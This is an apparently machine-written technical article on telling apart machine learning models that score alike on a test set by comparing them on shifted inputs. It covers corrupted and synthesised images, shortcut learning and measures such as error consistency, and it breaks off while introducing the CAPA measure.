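# Using out-of-distribution inputs to tell apart trained models that agree in distribution

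## Trained models, test sets and shifted inputs

In out-of-distribution comparison, researchers tell trained machine learning models apart by giving them the same inputs, unlike their training data, and looking at where the responses differ. They do this because models that score equally on an ordinary test, and give nearly the same answers on it, can behave quite differently on such inputs. Most of the work concerns image classifiers and language models.

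### Training and testing

A model here is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$. The input might be a photograph and the output one of a thousand category names. To train the model, a program runs it on examples with known answers, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse), changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Theorists treat the examples as random draws from a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, called the training distribution. $P$ stands for whatever process produced the data, and nobody can write it down for photographs or sentences.

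A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough weights can memorise them. Practitioners therefore keep some examples back, often by splitting a dataset at random, and evaluate the finished model on this held-out test set. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the inference that everyone then makes. The quantity of interest is the error rate of the model $f$ over the whole distribution,

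$$L_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y]\big],$$

and the error rate on a test set $S$ serves as an estimate of it:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y].$$

With 10,000 test items, the estimate has a sampling error of at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. The estimate applies to future inputs only if nobody tuned the model on the test set and those inputs also come from $P$. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from $P$. The contract does not cover performance on any single input or on any other distribution.

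Training also involves chance, since the weights usually start at random values and the program shuffles the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines both, so changing only the seed produces a model with different weights. Much of the work described below also involves fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) added a small classifier to BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned the combined model on one task a hundred times. Every run started from the same BERT weights, and only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples varied.

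### Three senses of agreement

Suppose that two such models do equally well on the held-out test set. "Equally well" can mean three things that are easy to confuse.

The weakest form of agreement in distribution is equal accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 of 100 images may give identical answers on all 100, or they may err on entirely different images and so disagree on twenty.

In a stricter sense, two models agree when they give the same answer on each input. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which they answer differently. Two models that are both right on an input must agree there, so high accuracy limits disagreement. If each model is 99% accurate, they can differ on at most 2% of the test set. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that accurate models therefore mostly agree on images drawn from the training distribution, however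 differently they arrive at their answers.

The third sense concerns what happens between input and output. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. If a layer has $D$ units and the researcher runs $N$ inputs through the network, the activations fill a table of $N$ rows and $D$ columns, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues distinguish measures of functional similarity, which compare two models' outputs on the same inputs, from measures of representational similarity, which compare their activations. Comparing activations takes more care because the order of a layer's units is arbitrary. Swapping two units, together with their connections to the next layer, can change the table without changing the function the network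 computes.

Neither family of measures can replace the other, because two models may produce the same outputs through dissimilar activations, and activations that a formula scores as similar may still lead to different outputs. Both kinds of score also depend on the inputs used to compute them. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high functional similarity may only mean that the inputs were easy.

### Kinds of shifted input

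An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or shifted, if it comes from a different one. A photograph that no model has ever processed is still in-distribution if the same process produced it and the training photographs. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expresses a shift as $P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$, where the subscripts stand for training and test.

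Researchers usually divide out-of-distribution inputs by what has changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a charcoal drawing of a dog is an unusual picture, but "dog" is still the correct label. Under semantic shift, the labels are new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a lathe. Covariate shift is more useful for comparing classifiers because the correct label is still among the options, so one can tell which model got it wrong.

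**Corrupted images.** A simple way to obtain shifted inputs is to corrupt ordinary ones. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including motion blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They made CIFAR-10-C in the same way from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The corruptions do not change what an image shows, so the original labels still apply. Researchers can also compare a model's answers on the corrupted and original versions of each image, and attribute any change to the corruption.

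**New copies of an old test set.** Collecting a test set again produces a much subtler shift. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took images from Flickr, as the original had, with upload dates in a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then sampled 10,000 of the images that passed. For CIFAR-10, they drew new images from the same larger collection as the original, and two graduate students on the team labelled them. Whether such copies count as out-of-distribution is debatable, and it is better to think of ImageNetV2 as being at the mild end of a scale of shifts. Some researchers class it as in-distribution, but nobody has a precise definition of either distribution, and it is hard to show that two distributions over photographs are identical.

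**Diagnostic sentence sets.** In language tasks, researchers often write inputs to test whether a model follows one suspected rule. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence. A model could do well on MNLI, the usual training set for this task, by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its own words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies it too. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that fit the rule and only 261 that contradict it. The new set, HANS, has equal numbers of both. It tests for the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates that support it and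 five that contradict it, with a thousand examples from each template. To keep unfamiliar vocabulary from causing failures, McCoy et al. chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions being tested.

HANS is a stress test, a set of inputs built to check one specific behaviour that the ordinary test set does not isolate. Some stress tests do not involve a new distribution. D'Amour and colleagues also use the term for splitting a standard test set into subgroups, for instance by skin type, and reporting performance on each.

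**Synthesised images.** Golan and colleagues generate images, called controversial stimuli, that two given models classify differently. Corruptions and newly collected images are not designed with a particular pair of models in mind, so they may not reveal a difference between them. The program of Golan and colleagues starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step, in the direction that makes model A more confident of one category and model B more confident of another, until A classifies the image as a 7, say, and B as a 3. The image needs no label in advance, because at least one of two incompatible answers must be wrong, and human viewers can be asked what they see.

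### Comparing, detecting and ranking

Most of the literature on shifted inputs pursues other aims than telling models apart, and its results do not transfer directly.

One large branch of the research is OOD detection. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the standard formulation, a yes-or-no decision on whether a given $x$ belongs to the training distribution. The purpose is to let a system flag unfamiliar inputs for further scrutiny (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026). Because the decision is about the input, a detector can work perfectly with a single model and reveal nothing about how that model differs from another.

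Another branch ranks models by robustness. Here several models do face the same shifted inputs, but each receives one overall score. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ of a corruption $c$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network that serves as the yardstick:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

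The mean over the 15 corruptions is the model's mean corruption error. This score is a sensible way to choose the more robust of two classifiers. But as with accuracy, two models may get the same score while failing on different corruptions, or on different images within each corruption. Telling such models apart requires comparing their responses to individual images.

### Out of distribution relative to what?

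Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. ImageNet-C is shifted for a model trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on its corruptions and to declare it if they do. It may not be shifted for a model trained on several hundred million web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a widely used collection of captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images like those in the benchmark.

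Test sets of drawings can also overlap with the training data. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet categories, is far from the photographs in ImageNet. But in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Deleting the duplicates does not make the sketches out of distribution, because other drawings can remain in the training data. A follow-up by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), distinguishes sample contamination, where the test image itself is in the training data, from domain contamination, where other images in the same style are. After images very similar to the test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining web images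 were still sketches, paintings or other renditions.

The available measures of how far a test set lies from a training set are rough. Li and colleagues look for similar images in the training data, check how hard the test set is for models trained on that data, and compute a distance between the two sets in the feature space of another network. Difficulty is the weakest evidence of the three, because a heavily obscured picture is hard for any observer, even when its style is familiar. The feature distance misses differences that the other network's features don't capture.

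Often the training set is not available to inspect. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers models that take both images and text, most of which come without their training data. It counts an object in an image as out-of-distribution if the object is peripheral to the scene or has an unusual form, and it identifies such cases using the scores that existing models assign. This is workable for building a hard benchmark but awkward for comparing models, because which inputs count as shifted then depends partly on how some models behave.

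Language models complicate the definition of OOD because developers train them in stages, first on a huge general corpus and then on instructions and human preferences, and each stage has its own distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore call an input OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding request in an odd format may be likely under the general corpus but unlikely under the instruction data. A benchmark can also be unusual in ways other than the text of its questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the prompt format, the scoring rule and the judge as parts of a language benchmark's distribution.

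Even with full access to the training data, researchers can miss overlap with a test set. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that restate a benchmark problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for about 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. Standard filters look mainly for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs of benchmark problems and restatements.

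The cleanest way to ensure that test inputs are out of distribution is to control the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues extracted 57 million natural images from LAION, so that drawings are again out of distribution for a model trained on that subset. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a similar approach on a small scale with text, training a character-level language model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no misspellings, and then introducing typos. Li and colleagues don't change the training data, but invent distortions too strange to be common on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures.

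How much the problem matters depends on the models being compared. If only one model's training data included sketches, a difference in performance on ImageNet-Sketch may reflect only that exposure. Models that differ only in random seed were trained on the same examples, so exposure cannot explain a difference between them, whether or not the inputs are truly out-of-distribution.

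## Why agreement on a test set does not settle behaviour elsewhere

Suppose two models give the same answer on 99% of a large test set. If another set of inputs contains the same kinds of input in different proportions, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often the models can disagree on it. If it contains new kinds of input, agreement on the test set gives no such bound for them, and the models' answers depend on which rules they learned in training.

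### How far agreement carries over

Write $D_P(f,g)$ for the probability that models $f$ and $g$ give different answers to an input drawn from $P$. Let $Q$ be another distribution over inputs, and let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of $P$ and $Q$. As long as $p$ is positive wherever $q$ is, one can write the disagreement under $Q$ as a weighted average over $P$:

$$D_Q(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq g(x)]\right].$$

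Statisticians use the same identity to correct for covariate shift. As *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) explains, multiplying a loss by the density ratio $q/p$ turns an average over the source data into the loss on the target data. Here the "loss" is 1 when the models differ and 0 when they agree. If $Q$ is at most $w$ times as dense as $P$ everywhere, the ratio never exceeds $w$, and therefore

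$$D_Q(f,g) \leq w\,D_P(f,g).$$

Suppose two models disagree on 1% of the test distribution, and no input is more than $w = 20$ times as common under the new distribution $Q$ as under the test distribution. The models can then disagree on at most 20% of inputs from $Q$. They reach that limit if every input on which they disagree is 20 times as common under $Q$, so nobody can tighten the bound without knowing where the models disagree. If $w$ is 100 or more, the bound is useless because it allows the models to disagree on every input.

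For images and text, $w$ is often very large. A shift that doubles the frequency of each of ten independent features makes the combination of all ten $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as common, although no single feature has changed much. $Q$ may also include inputs that $P$ never produces. If these make up a share $\varepsilon$ of $Q$, the models may differ on all of them, and the bound becomes $D_Q \leq w D_P + \varepsilon$, where $w$ now covers only the rest of $Q$. When all of $Q$ lies outside the training distribution, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $D_P$ gives no bound on $D_Q$.

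Disagreement can also fall under a shift, since $Q$ may favour inputs on which the models agree. Klabunde and colleagues write in their survey that out-of-distribution inputs "tend to amplify functional differences", but only in passing and without data or a citation. There is still reason to expect this tendency, because training penalises errors on common inputs most heavily. Two accurate models must therefore agree on most common inputs and differ mainly on inputs to which $P$ gives little weight. A shift away from the common inputs has a fair chance of giving more weight to those on which the models differ, unless the new inputs are so easy or so hard that every model gets the same ones right.

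### Colour and shape

Suppose a dataset contains pictures of circles and squares, where 99% of the circles are red and 99% of the squares are blue. One model answers "circle" or "square" using only shape, and another uses only colour. They disagree only on the pictures where shape and colour conflict, which make up 1% of an ordinary test set. If the labels always follow shape, the shape model scores 100% and the colour model scores 99%. If the labels follow shape in half of the conflicting pictures and colour in the rest, both models score 99.5%, so their accuracy doesn't tell them apart.

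If we assign the two colours at random, the cues conflict in half of the pictures, and the models differ on all of those. Conflicting pictures are now 50 times as common as before, so $w = 50$, and the models disagree exactly as much as the bound allows. If the cues always conflict, $w$ is 100 and the models differ on every picture.

Shifted inputs also make a difference much cheaper to find. If two models differ on a share $d$ of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one difference among $n$ independent draws is $1-(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

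$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)} \approx \frac{3}{d} \quad \text{for small } d.$$

| Share of inputs on which the models differ | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one difference |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% (ordinary test set in the example) | 299 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 50% (random colours) | 5 |
| 100% (cues always conflict) | 1 |

The same formula shows that agreement on every test input proves little about behaviour elsewhere. Two models that agree on all 10,000 test inputs may still disagree on up to about 0.03% of the distribution, at 95% confidence. Under a shift with a density ratio of 3,400, they could disagree on every input.

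### Which rule training tends to find

The gap between the colour model and the shape model matters because training often does not produce the shape rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two classes in both the training set and an ordinary test set, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared in other positions.

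Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies more on the first, as shown by its answers on inputs where the two conflict.

When several cues fit the training data perfectly, networks usually rely on the simplest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. The networks still classified perfectly when the photographs were shuffled among the test images, but performance fell to chance when the digits were shuffled instead. Larger networks,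 regularisation and ensembles did not change the outcome. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that treats the top-ranked spectral components as the most important features, and finds networks that do use the photographs in this task. This shows that the photographs are learnable, even though ordinary training tends to produce networks that ignore them.

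In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to the colour and shape example. They trained networks on simple drawn objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on every combination of these properties. A plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer (an image model built on the architecture of language models) all relied mainly on colour, and the ranking of cues hardly varied over ten random initialisations. Scimeca and colleagues explain that far more settings of the weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

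Networks can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label more accurately. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how often it gives the right label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the more predictive feature was right 90% of the time and the less predictive one 85%, but the less predictive feature had 64 times the amplitude in the input. Networks relied on the less predictive feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it.

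The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as if it looked for the shortest description of the data. A candidate rule costs a fixed number of bits $L$ to describe, plus an average of $k$ extra bits per example for the labels it predicts badly, so its total cost for $N$ examples is $L + Nk$. A simple rule has a small $L$ and a complex but accurate one has a small $k$. The accurate rule becomes cheaper when

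$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{k_{\text{simple}} - k_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the shape rule took 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule and saved half a bit per example, the switch to the shape rule would come at 2,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues checked the prediction on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether a digit was 5 or more. Colour matched the label in 75% of the images, and the digit always did. Small networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when data were plentiful. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. But more data did not always lead to a rule that would hold elsewhere. In another version, the digits were only 85% reliable, and a coded strip of pixels showed which of two colour schemes applied to the image. With enough data, the networks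 switched from relying on the digit to relying on the strip, a rule that would fail on images with new codes. At least for these toy images and very simple networks, behaviour on shifted inputs follows a law that one can state in advance.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can follow a shortcut instead of the true rule when examples where the two conflict are very rare. Each input has $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, while the third entry equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. A two-layer network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using small batches of examples. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs grow longer, the network's accuracy tends to 1 where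 the third entry matches the label and to 0 where it conflicts. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut present. Accuracy on an ordinary test set would still be almost perfect, near $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ stays constant, preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, without losing the shortcut.

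Which feature a network relies on depends partly on details of training that a test score does not reflect, so two networks that agree on a test set can disagree on shifted inputs. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer and faster method for updating weights. They trained the same kind of network on handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The SGD model's answers matched the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon model's matched the pixel more often, although both had the same training data. SGD's advantage on digits without the pixel disappeared when the pixel was bright enough, so neither method is safer in general.

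Architecture can have a similar effect. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used cues that require a network to find a hidden subset of bits and determine whether it contains an odd number of ones. Transformers performed better than plain networks when a cue was often wrong, and worse when it involved many bits. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so architecture alone may not explain the contrast. With two cues and at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better cue. Enough data can therefore lead different models to learn the same rule, provided that the data include examples where the cues disagree.

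A language model can rely much more or less on a shortcut with little change in its test score. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three language models on classification tasks, broke the resulting change in the weights into ranked components, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this narrowed the performance gap due to the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that have equal average test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

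### Is behaviour far from the training data arbitrary?

Two models that respond differently to shifted inputs may still use the same strategy. Training constrains a model only on inputs like the training data, and its answers on other inputs may be accidents of the final weights. Suppose that two models both classify by colour, but neither was trained on green. Given a green square, one may treat it as red and the other as blue, so they disagree despite using the same strategy. A colour model and a shape model may also happen to agree on the square, even though their strategies differ.

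The objection is sound for inputs such as green squares. It also applies to random noise and to objects from categories that the models never learned, where no available answer is correct. If the two models differ on such inputs, that matters to anyone who will run them there, but it is poor evidence about how they classify ordinary inputs.

The objection does not apply to a shift that only changes proportions. In the colour and shape example, red squares make up a small share of the training data, so a test set full of them contains nothing that the models have not been trained on. The objection also applies only weakly to new combinations of familiar parts. If the training data contained no red squares, the colour rule and the shape rule would still each give a definite answer for one, because red and square are both familiar. In the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, two of the three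 architectures followed colour on nearly all combinations and scored 33.3% on the other cues, which is exactly what a pure colour rule gives with three classes. Accidental behaviour would not match one cue so closely across repeated runs.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) tested unfamiliar values and unfamiliar combinations separately. The networks classified photographs of faces as male or female, with hair colour as the irrelevant cue.

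| Task and shift | Average accuracy, in distribution | Average accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, new hair colours | 97.85% | 87.81% |
| Faces, familiar hair colours paired differently with the labels | 99.13% | 28.34% |
| Digits, new colours | 93.88% | 37.90% |
| Digits, familiar colours paired differently with the labels | 97.64% | 0.28% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the faces and 10% on the digits. Accuracy far below that means the networks made systematic errors, which reliance on colour would produce but arbitrary behaviour would not. The fall to 37.90% on digits in new colours is harder to interpret, since it could come from a misleading rule or from erratic answers to unfamiliar colours. The re-paired faces also revealed differences between models that the ordinary test did not. Two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNeXt50, scored 99.36% and 99.41% in distribution,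 but 25.27% and 37.52% after the shift.

Recombining cues tests only the cues that the researcher thought to vary. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on faces whose age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label, and found that none of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy. The networks probably also used some unlabelled cue.

A combination can also be so odd that it is unclear how to interpret it. Geirhos and colleagues held that standard image networks classify mainly by texture, partly because such networks label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), people classify these composites almost exclusively by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on the architecture. Because people agree, the composites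 have a usable correct answer, and the difference between people and networks is real. But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that forcing a choice between conflicting cues confounds the measurement. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, and concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape, which would mean the composites did not correctly identify how networks differ from people.

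When two models disagree on an image corrupted by blur or noise, they may be using different strategies, or one may only be less robust to that corruption.

Evidence from inside the models can help show whether different answers reflect different strategies. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four items from any of seven input codes to any of seven outputs, but showed it only 14 of the 49 pairings. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted those pairings perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers on the remaining 35. Its shared layer had an approximate rank of four, one dimension for each item, which is consistent with a single rule for all the codes. The Muon network's shared layer had a much higher effective rank, which Dragutinović and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised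 the pairings one by one.

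## How disagreement between two models is measured

Researchers commonly use about half a dozen formulas to compare two models' outputs, and the same answers can score as identical on one formula and quite different on another. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which compares a language model's answers across languages, gives a small example that can be read as six questions with the options 0, 1 and 2. The correct answers are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2. Model $f$ answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and model $g$ answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, so both are right on the first five questions and choose different wrong options on the sixth.

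### Accuracy difference and disagreement

The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy, which is 0 here. It requires labelled inputs and doesn't show which inputs each model gets wrong. A large difference does show that the models disagree, since two models whose accuracies differ by 12 points must give different answers on at least 12% of the inputs.

Disagreement, the share of inputs on which the answers differ, can be written as

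$$D(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)].$$

In the example it is one in six, or 0.17. Disagreement needs no labels, which is a real advantage on shifted inputs that nobody has labelled. The drawback is that the models' error rates, $e_f$ and $e_g$, confine it to between $|e_f-e_g|$ and $\min(e_f+e_g,\,1)$. One remedy in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues is to report where $D$ falls within that range:

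$$D_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{D-|e_f-e_g|}{\min(e_f+e_g,\,1)-|e_f-e_g|}.$$

Both error rates in the example are 1/6, so disagreement could have been anywhere from 0 to 1/3, and the scaled score is 0.5.

Scaling does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. Suppose two models make independent errors on a two-class task. If both are 95% accurate, they disagree on 9.5% of inputs out of a maximum of 10%, for a scaled score of 0.95. If both are 60% accurate, they disagree on 48% out of a maximum of 80%, for a score of 0.60. The less accurate pair looks more alike, even though the errors are independent in both cases.

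### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is a formula from 1960 for comparing human raters. It fixes the score of unrelated raters at zero. Let $p_o = 1-D$ be the observed agreement, and let $p_e$ be the agreement that two independent raters would reach if each gave every answer as often as the real ones do. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e=\sum_{c} s_f(c)\,s_g(c),$$

where $s_f(c)$ is the share of inputs to which $f$ gives answer $c$. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative score. The six questions give $p_e = 0.417$ and $\kappa = 0.71$.

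Kappa on answers needs no labels, but it corrects only for how common each answer is, not for the models' accuracy. With ten equally common classes, the expected chance agreement $p_e$ is about 0.1 for any two models that give each answer equally often. Two models that are 95% accurate with independent errors then have a kappa of about 0.89 because both are usually right.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore applied kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. Their measure is called error consistency. The observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the accuracies are $a_f$ and $a_g$, models with independent errors would overlap on a share

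$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_f a_g + (1-a_f)(1-a_g),$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Computing error consistency requires labels and a record of every answer. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that the numerator of error consistency is twice the covariance between the two models' records of right and wrong answers. When the models are equally accurate, error consistency is therefore the ordinary correlation between those records.

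Geirhos and colleagues reason that two systems with the same strategy should find the same inputs hard, so consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. But the measure does not distinguish one wrong answer from another. In the six-question example it gives 1, the score for perfect consistency, even though the models give different answers to the only question they get wrong.

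### When accuracy falls

Accuracy usually drops under a shift, so two models can disagree on more inputs. Suppose two models are each 95% accurate in distribution and are either both right or both wrong on 92% of inputs. On shifted inputs, each is 60% accurate, and they are both right or both wrong on 70%.

| | In distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 91% | 45% |
| Both models wrong | 1% | 25% |
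| Only one model right | 8% | 30% |
| Observed overlap | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Overlap from independent errors | 0.905 | 0.52 |
| Error consistency | 0.16 | 0.375 |

Under the shift, the models' raw overlap fell but their error consistency rose, because their in-distribution overlap was barely higher than independent errors would produce at that accuracy. When one model is wrong on an in-distribution input, the other is also wrong 20% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. On shifted inputs, the other is also wrong 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% for independent errors.

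*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets $\kappa$, for two equally accurate models, as the share of outcomes that the second model would have to copy from the first, with the rest independent, to produce the observed overlap. By that reading, the second model would copy about 16% of its outcomes in distribution and 37.5% under the shift.

The 30% in the table is the more useful number for someone replacing one model with the other, because it measures how often the outcome will change. Error consistency is the better guide to whether the same inputs are difficult for both models.

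Still, a rise in error consistency does not have to mean that the models became more alike. Suppose half of the shifted images are slightly blurred and half severely, and both models are 95% accurate on the first half and 25% on the second. Average accuracy is again 60%. Even if errors are independent within each half, the overlaps are 0.905 and 0.625, which average to 0.765. Error consistency over the whole set is then

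$$\frac{0.765-0.52}{0.48} = 0.51,$$

produced entirely by the mixture of easy and hard images. It is safer to calculate kappa separately for each type and strength of corruption and then average, as researchers did in the largest comparison that Klein and colleagues re-analysed. Images still vary in difficulty within each group, so some of the effect remains.

Unequal accuracy causes the opposite problem. If one model stays at 95% under the shift and the other falls to 60%, they can overlap on at most 65% of inputs. The expected overlap is 59%, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.15, even if the weaker model fails on every input that the stronger one gets wrong. If one model is perfect and the other is not, error consistency is always 0. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing inputs that the reference classifier gets right half the time. Error consistency then equals the copied share, regardless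 of the other model's accuracy. Their reference is a group of people, but the algebra is the same for a model.

### Probabilities and different wrong answers

The measures so far use only each model's final answer. Most classifiers also assign a probability to every option, and a tiny change in those probabilities can flip the answer. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, they disagree. A model that gives the same options 99% and 1% agrees with one that gives them 51% and 49%, although the first is nearly certain and the second is close to guessing.

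Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities directly. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two models' probabilities on input $i$, and $M_i$ is their average, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,M_i)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,M_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}.$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The near-tie scores 0.0002 and the second pair 0.19, the reverse of their order when only predicted labels are compared. The calculation requires no true labels, but it does require the models' probabilities, which the owner of a commercial model may not release. It also doesn't correct for accuracy, so any two accurate and confident models get a low score.

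Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to combine these properties in one measure. They wanted it to correct for accuracy, count different wrong answers as disagreement and use the probabilities. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and define it for multiple-choice questions. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

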